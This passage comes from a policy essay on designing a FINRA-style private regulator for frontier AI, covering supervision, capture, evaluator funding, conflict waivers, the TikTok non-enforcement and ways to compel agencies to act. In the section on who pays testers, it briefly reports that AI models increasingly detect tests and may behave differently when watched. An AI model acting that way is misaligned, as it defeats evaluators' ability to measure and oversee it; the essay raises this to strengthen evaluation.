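The board would therefore protect the drafting of rules, the testing and the evidence much more than the decision to ban. That protection is still worth having, because a scientist employed by the private body could report an unwelcome result without fearing for a government job. To protect the decision as well, Congress could forbid the agency to suspend a model for more than a few days without a written finding from the body's testers, unless a judge approved the suspension. The judge is needed because the board might otherwise shield its own members.

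The agency could also apply pressure less visibly. It would approve the budget, and it could veto new governors until the board proposed someone it found more agreeable. Thomas would require public comment, stated reasons and court review when the agency edits rules, but he sets no similar limits on its vetoes.

The SEC, which Bessent's plan would put in charge, shows how close a supervisor can be to the White House. Trump announced on social media that the agency's chairman would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory (*Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term*, The Straits Times, 2026). The SEC gave no details, and a binding rule would face legal obstacles. But a president who expects the agency to mandate his preferred term may well expect it to follow his wishes about an AI company.

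A court might also refuse to treat the board as private. In 2010 the Supreme Court heard a case about an accounting regulator that Congress had set up as a non-profit corporation. Both sides accepted that its members were government officers, and the Court struck down part of their protection from dismissal. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would choose its own, so his design is less open to this challenge. The risk would be lower still if the statute did not name the first governors. But one of the three judges in *Alpine*, Justin Walker, thought that FINRA itself was probably using executive power that belongs to officials under the president.

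In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) describes the underlying difficulty of supervising a private regulator. Under loose government supervision, the regulator uses public power without answering to the public, but close supervision brings back the delays and approvals that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Government supervision of the securities industry's self-regulatory bodies has steadily tightened. In the 1930s an SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over these bodies' rules and penalties. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over a trading database that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). It cited cost and clumsy management, and most commenters supported the idea. An AI body's independence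 might shrink in the same way, through a series of reasonable decisions by its supervisor.

Frazier would instead create several private testing bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under the agency that already handles its subject. The government would make every decision to suspend a model or exclude a company, or would have to review it promptly before it took effect. No single body could then decide a developer's future. But few people can test frontier models, and dividing them among several bodies could leave each one short of staff. A general-purpose model would also need approval from most of the bodies.

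### Failures in finance and a club of five

Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow part in governing AI but are no substitute for public oversight. He worries that the wrong system would benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

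The history of finance largely supports him. In the 1996 case, an industry body neglected its duties while the firms it policed influenced it. In 2009 FINRA's own review found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. But a government agency would not necessarily have done better. The SEC had also received warnings about Stanford for years, and it failed to catch Bernard Madoff despite several investigations. This record is a reason to have two enforcers that can each open a case. Thomas's design provides for that, but it is unclear whether Google's does.

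Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. Those companies could switch agencies, as developers could switch auditors under Google's plan. Thomas's levy would prevent this, because everyone would have to pay a single body.

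The paper proposes separating the work further. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe, AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Companies would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect the standards well, although nobody has yet offered the outside money. The paper also warns that public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time, drawing a board away from the public's priorities even when the number of public seats stays the same.

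The small number of developers is a harder problem. FINRA's three thousand brokerages have different interests, and no single one matters much to it. An American AI body might have five to ten members. If five companies filled five industry seats by simple majority, three of them could vote together and take every seat. Amazon and Google both hold large stakes in Anthropic, which makes this more likely. Giving each company one vote for one candidate would prevent a sweep, but each would then probably elect its own representative, which is the arrangement Thomas wanted to avoid.

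He replies that the independent majority would hold these blocs in check, and that rivalry would keep enforcement honest because each member wants the others scrutinised. The dental case shows the danger of relying on rivalry, since dentists wanted the teeth whiteners scrutinised mainly because the whiteners charged less. Rivalry would help bring cases forward, but the industry governors should not vote on a competitor's case. Under Thomas's design the whole board hears the first appeal, so the statute would need to send it to a panel of independent governors only.

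Some officials distrust the approach. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Conservatives have also attacked SROs as an extension of government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports an AI version, but recalls that the newspaper earlier described SROs as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

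Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as high salaries and industry funding, but says it never has, while it has repeatedly created SROs. He would start without Congress if necessary. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. This would be quick, but it would tie government contracts to standards approved by an official under the president, without the legal protections that make the full design attractive. A developer that fell out with the White House could lose its contracts, much as Anthropic did.

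### Developers who would have no vote

Foreign companies would have to obey the private body's rules but could not vote or hold seats. Thomas's reasons are that foreign nationals can't obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or examine an American model's hacking abilities. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

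Cloud companies and resellers could not offer Americans a foreign model that runs on its maker's servers until the private body had certified it. The model's American competitors would help run that body, and they have a great deal at stake. Eastland and Cook reported that in July a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which rivalled more expensive American systems, contributed to a fall in AI-related shares.

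The supervising agency would directly oversee open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run. It would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. A company that deployed one would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous. This arrangement would keep closed developers from judging the free products that undercut them, and it would spare small companies the cost of testing. Individuals could still download unregistered weights. Thomas admits that his rules would cover businesses better than private users, but he thinks businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

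The agency would still rely on the private body's standards unless it wrote its own. Those standards could include a test that no open-weight model could pass, however harmless, such as a requirement that the developer be able to switch the model off remotely. Hassabis proposes putting open-source representatives on the board, which would help catch such rules early. The representatives would need votes, because advisers can only raise objections.

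Foreign developers could have some protection without seats. They could be given the same tests as American companies, a written explanation of any failure, and the right to appeal to the agency and then to a court. Thomas gives members that right of appeal but does not say whether outsiders would have it. The teeth whiteners had no seat on North Carolina's dental board either, and they were freed from its cease-and-desist letters only after the FTC, an outside authority, took up their case.

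Allied governments may object even if the tests are fair. Nguyen and her colleagues doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards, and they propose reserving seats on it for allied representatives. Google and Thomas both favour agreements under which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. Such agreements would spare a French developer such as Mistral a second test by its American rivals, but they would help a Chinese developer only if the United States and China trusted each other's tests.

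## What evidence there is for safeguards against self-dealing and political pressure

Mark Thomas's plan for an industry body assumes that testers paid from a compulsory levy will report more honestly than testers paid by the developer, and that directors whom the president cannot dismiss will stand up to him. A large randomised trial supports the first assumption. The evidence on legal protection for officials is mixed, and researchers know less about rules on investments and later careers. Most of these safeguards do little when a government declines to enforce a ban.

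### Who chooses and pays the tester

The Indian state of Gujarat has required some of its most polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid them, and some auditors would sell a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

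Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board for two years to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the state's two largest cities to a new system. Each of these factories had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

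Under the old system, 29 percent of audits wrongly reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The new system made such false passes 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors. The factories also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the average reduction at 28 percent. In 2015 the board extended the reform across the state, using software to assign the auditors so that officials could not choose them either.

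The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Even with a fixed fee, a factory could bribe the auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and occasional checks would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

AI developers choose their evaluators, much as Gujarat's factories did. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. Under the field's voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models from inside the company, but also helps Anthropic promote its products to businesses. METR, another non-profit evaluator, takes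 no payment from developers but acknowledges that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

None of these arrangements proves that an evaluator has softened a report. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the dishonesty only because someone repeated the readings, and AI evaluation has no regular equivalent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a similar system for AI. A fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers and choose, assign and pay the evaluators. It would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they tested, which would rule out arrangements like Accenture's.

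The fees would have to be compulsory. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The board still depends on Meta for later payments.

Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy for AI, because two competent, honest teams may find different faults in the same model, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If pay depended on agreement, an evaluator would lose money for finding a danger that the second team missed. The second team should therefore rerun the first team's recorded tests, and evaluators should earn nothing extra for reaching the same conclusions.

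Independent evaluators can still produce misleading results if developers control what they see. Gujarat's factories knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days. AI models are getting better at detecting tests, and OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that suspect they are being watched. Companies can also test many versions and publicise only the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, before releasing Llama 4. Evaluators would need to report every attempt and confirm that the version they tested is the one on sale.

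### Legal protection for officials

Gilardi and Maggetti found only a weak link between European regulators' independence in law and in practice. Research on central banks suggests that the link depends on the country. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared 72 countries. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor was replaced predicted inflation much better.

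These comparisons cannot prove that the laws caused the results, because a country whose voters hate inflation may both protect its central bank and elect governments that spend carefully. Still, the difference between the two groups makes sense, because a fixed term protects an official only if the government respects it. Anyone judging a new AI regulator should therefore check how many of its leaders leave early, as well as what its statute says.

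Protection from dismissal also doesn't prevent companies from influencing officials, as the criminal inquiry into the board of Italy's data protection authority suggests. That risk calls for rules on the jobs and money officials may accept.

### Jobs after government

An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, but she may also be tougher, because companies also want to hire people who have proved their skill in difficult cases. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

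*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 cases of misleading accounts. Those who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. The patents they granted were also of lower quality.

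A likely explanation is that trial lawyers impress potential employers by winning cases, while patent examiners can impress them by approving their applications, since firms that apply for many patents can see who approved them. Someone who tests frontier models is closer to the examiner's position, because there are few developers and each knows who wrote its report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a cooling-off period before auditors can join a company they audited, and a public register of conflicts of interest. Neither career study tested a cooling-off period, so the evidence for one is indirect. In the patent study, examiners were lenient towards possible employers generally, which suggests that a ban covering only the audited company would be too narrow. A ban on working for any developer would be broad enough but would discourage good engineers from joining the regulator.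 Paying departing staff during a ban of six months or a year would make it less of a deterrent, at some public expense.

### Investments and the waivers for David Sacks

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. An employee's agency can waive this rule if it decides the interest is too small to affect the employee's work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, received such waivers while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. As a part-time "special government employee", he could remain a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

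Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency assets, of which he personally owned at least $85 million. A White House memo of June 2025 indicated that he was also selling his stakes in large AI companies such as Meta and xAI, according to Axios (2025). But he and his firm still held 449 stakes in companies linked to AI, according to a New York Times count cited by Gizmodo.

A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), describes the reasoning behind his March 2025 cryptocurrency waiver. The White House acknowledged that he could affect the value of his investments, but let him keep some private holdings because they made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investment assets. This test is generous to rich officials. For someone with $500 million, 3.8 percent is $19 million, which most people would find hard to ignore. Warren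 also pointed out that outsiders could not check the figure because his financial disclosure form was not public.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said David Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments at substantial cost to himself. He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments (Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025)). He also denied the Times's conclusion that he had positioned himself to benefit, according to Fortune (2025).

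Sacks's sales were a real sacrifice, but selling shares in a few large companies could not remove his financial interest in policies that affected almost the whole industry, including hundreds of smaller companies. He helped shape an executive order against state AI laws, and US controls on chip exports to China became looser during his time in the post. He might have given the same advice if he had held no investments.

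The ethics office's approval is only partly reassuring. According to the March waiver, the office was consulted but the decision was the White House's, and Trump had dismissed the office's Senate-confirmed director. For officials who can ban an AI developer, the statute should have someone outside the president's staff decide on waivers and should require the amounts involved to be published.

Stepping aside from particular cases would not have worked for Sacks, because he would have had to avoid most of AI policy. It works better for an official who decides a case about one company, but even then the rule should cover relatives' investments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, a major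 Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Lutnick also signed the order that shut down Anthropic's models in June, so a future secretary could own shares in a company that supplies every developer he might restrict.

Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work in 12 months. Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports that he became co-chair of the president's science and technology council instead. He later joined the work of the Super Intelligence Force as an outsider. A limit on days in one post is a weak safeguard if the same person can keep advising from another.

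### Influence on the rules themselves

Companies can also gain an advantage before any case begins, by shaping the rules. In 2024, Wei, Ezell and their colleagues asked 17 experts how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. These figures reflect what a small group believed, so they cannot show how often companies succeeded.

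Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, measured success more directly by comparing nearly 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes agencies made before finalizing the rules. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses requested but not towards what other groups wanted. This may be partly because businesses wrote better comments, with more technical detail. Even so, that would give large developers an advantage when an AI agency asks for public comments on a proposed test.

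Since the 2024 interviews, AI companies have sought more from government and got some of it. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months to override state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order instructing the Justice Department to challenge such laws. The same month, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The administration had its own reasons for both decisions, including wanting a single national policy, so the timing alone does not prove that lobbying worked.

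The Megaspeed case is more worrying for enforcement. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce imposed export restrictions on Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the case became a scandal. There may be an innocent explanation, since the Justice Department handles criminal cases. If officials had to record every contact with a company about an open investigation, a congressional committee or inspector could check whether that explanation is true.

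Election spending is another source of political pressure. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Because the companies disagree, the industry as a whole is less likely to capture a regulator, but politicians are more likely to see each developer as a friend or an enemy. A minister who bans a developer that funded his opponents will look partisan even if its model is dangerous.

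### The TikTok law

In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, the app would lose access to American app stores and web hosting. Members of both parties feared that China's government would use the app to collect data or spread propaganda. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

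Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. The law let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was making significant progress (CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026)). He granted five, each lasting between 75 and 120 days, according to the lawsuit described in Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (2026). Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores in January 2025 but restored it the following month, after the Attorney General assured them they would not face penalties.

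In January 2026, a joint venture owned mostly by US-based investors took over TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit of 20 percent. The law forbids the new owners to cooperate with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, but a lawsuit over the sale alleges that ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture. Congress, however, let the president decide whether a sale qualified, as CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban* (2026) explains. Some of the investors had raised money for Trump's campaign or invested in his family's businesses, according to KIOS's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026).

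The TikTok ban took effect on schedule and carried heavy penalties, but it failed because only the US Attorney General could enforce it. An AI law that automatically banned the release of untested models would have the same weakness if one official under the president could promise not to punish anyone. Trump's supporters can fairly say that he kept a popular app available and eventually got a sale, but Congress had already decided how long to wait, and the Supreme Court had upheld that decision.

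### What could make a government act

A statute can set a deadline for an agency to act, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts order action that the agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that courts can do this only when the law requires the agency to take a specific step. A judge could order the Commerce Secretary to decide by a set date whether a model was too dangerous, but usually could not dictate the decision, so the Secretary could comply by declaring the model safe.

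Published reasons would make that declaration harder to defend. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars because they did not come from the statute. The agency took more than two years to reach a new finding. Courts are much more reluctant to review a decision not to act against a particular offender, which *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) generally leaves to the agency unless the statute gives clear instructions. Congress could therefore require the regulator to act whenever a model fails a named test, and to publish its reasons if it believes the test was wrong.

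Someone must also have the right to sue. The two investors challenging the TikTok deal own shares in Google's and Facebook's parent companies, which compete with the app. They say the government's failure to enforce the law cost them money. The government replied that they had sued too late and lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake (MLex, *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). On 20 July, 18 months after the original deadline, the D.C. Circuit referred that dispute to the judges who would hear the case (Vamshidhar and Ligon, *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, 2026).

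Ordinary citizens would find it even harder to sue over an AI model, because a disaster that hasn't happened has not injured anyone in particular. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court did not let even two states challenge the federal government's policy on immigration arrests. Competitors can more easily show lost sales, but they might sue to force a good product off the market. A court can deal with that by examining the evidence rather than the plaintiff's motives, as officials should have done with Amazon's tip about Fable.

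US election law offers a useful model. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days, the person who filed it can go to court. If the court rules against the Commission and it doesn't comply within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged offender directly. An AI statute could set much shorter deadlines and give state attorneys general the same right. The attorneys general would still need access to the test results, and those in states with large AI industries might have their own reasons not to sue.

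### When safeguards conflict

Strict rules against industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and British government AI evaluations, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many such experts own shares in frontier developers. But *Law Proofing the Future* warns that the companies supplying policymakers with expertise have interests of their own, so a regulator without its own experts would depend on the industry in another way.

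Suppose a regulator employs ten specialists, of whom four own shares in OpenAI, three in Google, two in Anthropic and one in no developer. If the four with OpenAI shares step aside from a case about that company, six remain, but five of them own shares in a rival that might gain from a ban. Excluding those five as well would leave one person to do all the work. Requiring specialists to sell their shares before joining would solve the problem for those who can sell, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former AI company staff often cannot do so for some time. Until then, they could design tests and explain results without deciding cases.

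Random assignment can also send the wrong expert, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about hacking. Gujarat's auditors were easier to interchange because they all measured the same pollutants. The fund administrator could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each kind of test, but with only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, some lists would be very short. A developer could then guess who would test its next model and offer that organisation other work beforehand.

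Deadlines that stop a regulator from ignoring a danger can leave evaluators too little time to find it. And if a regulator left details of a working attack out of its published reasons, the public would have to trust the court or congressional committee that had read the full version.

Requiring the regulator to act whenever a model fails a test would reduce favouritism, but a model that failed only because the test was faulty would also be banned. A short suspension, followed by a retest by a different team, would limit the damage. The regulator would need to keep that second team ready, even in years when no model failed.
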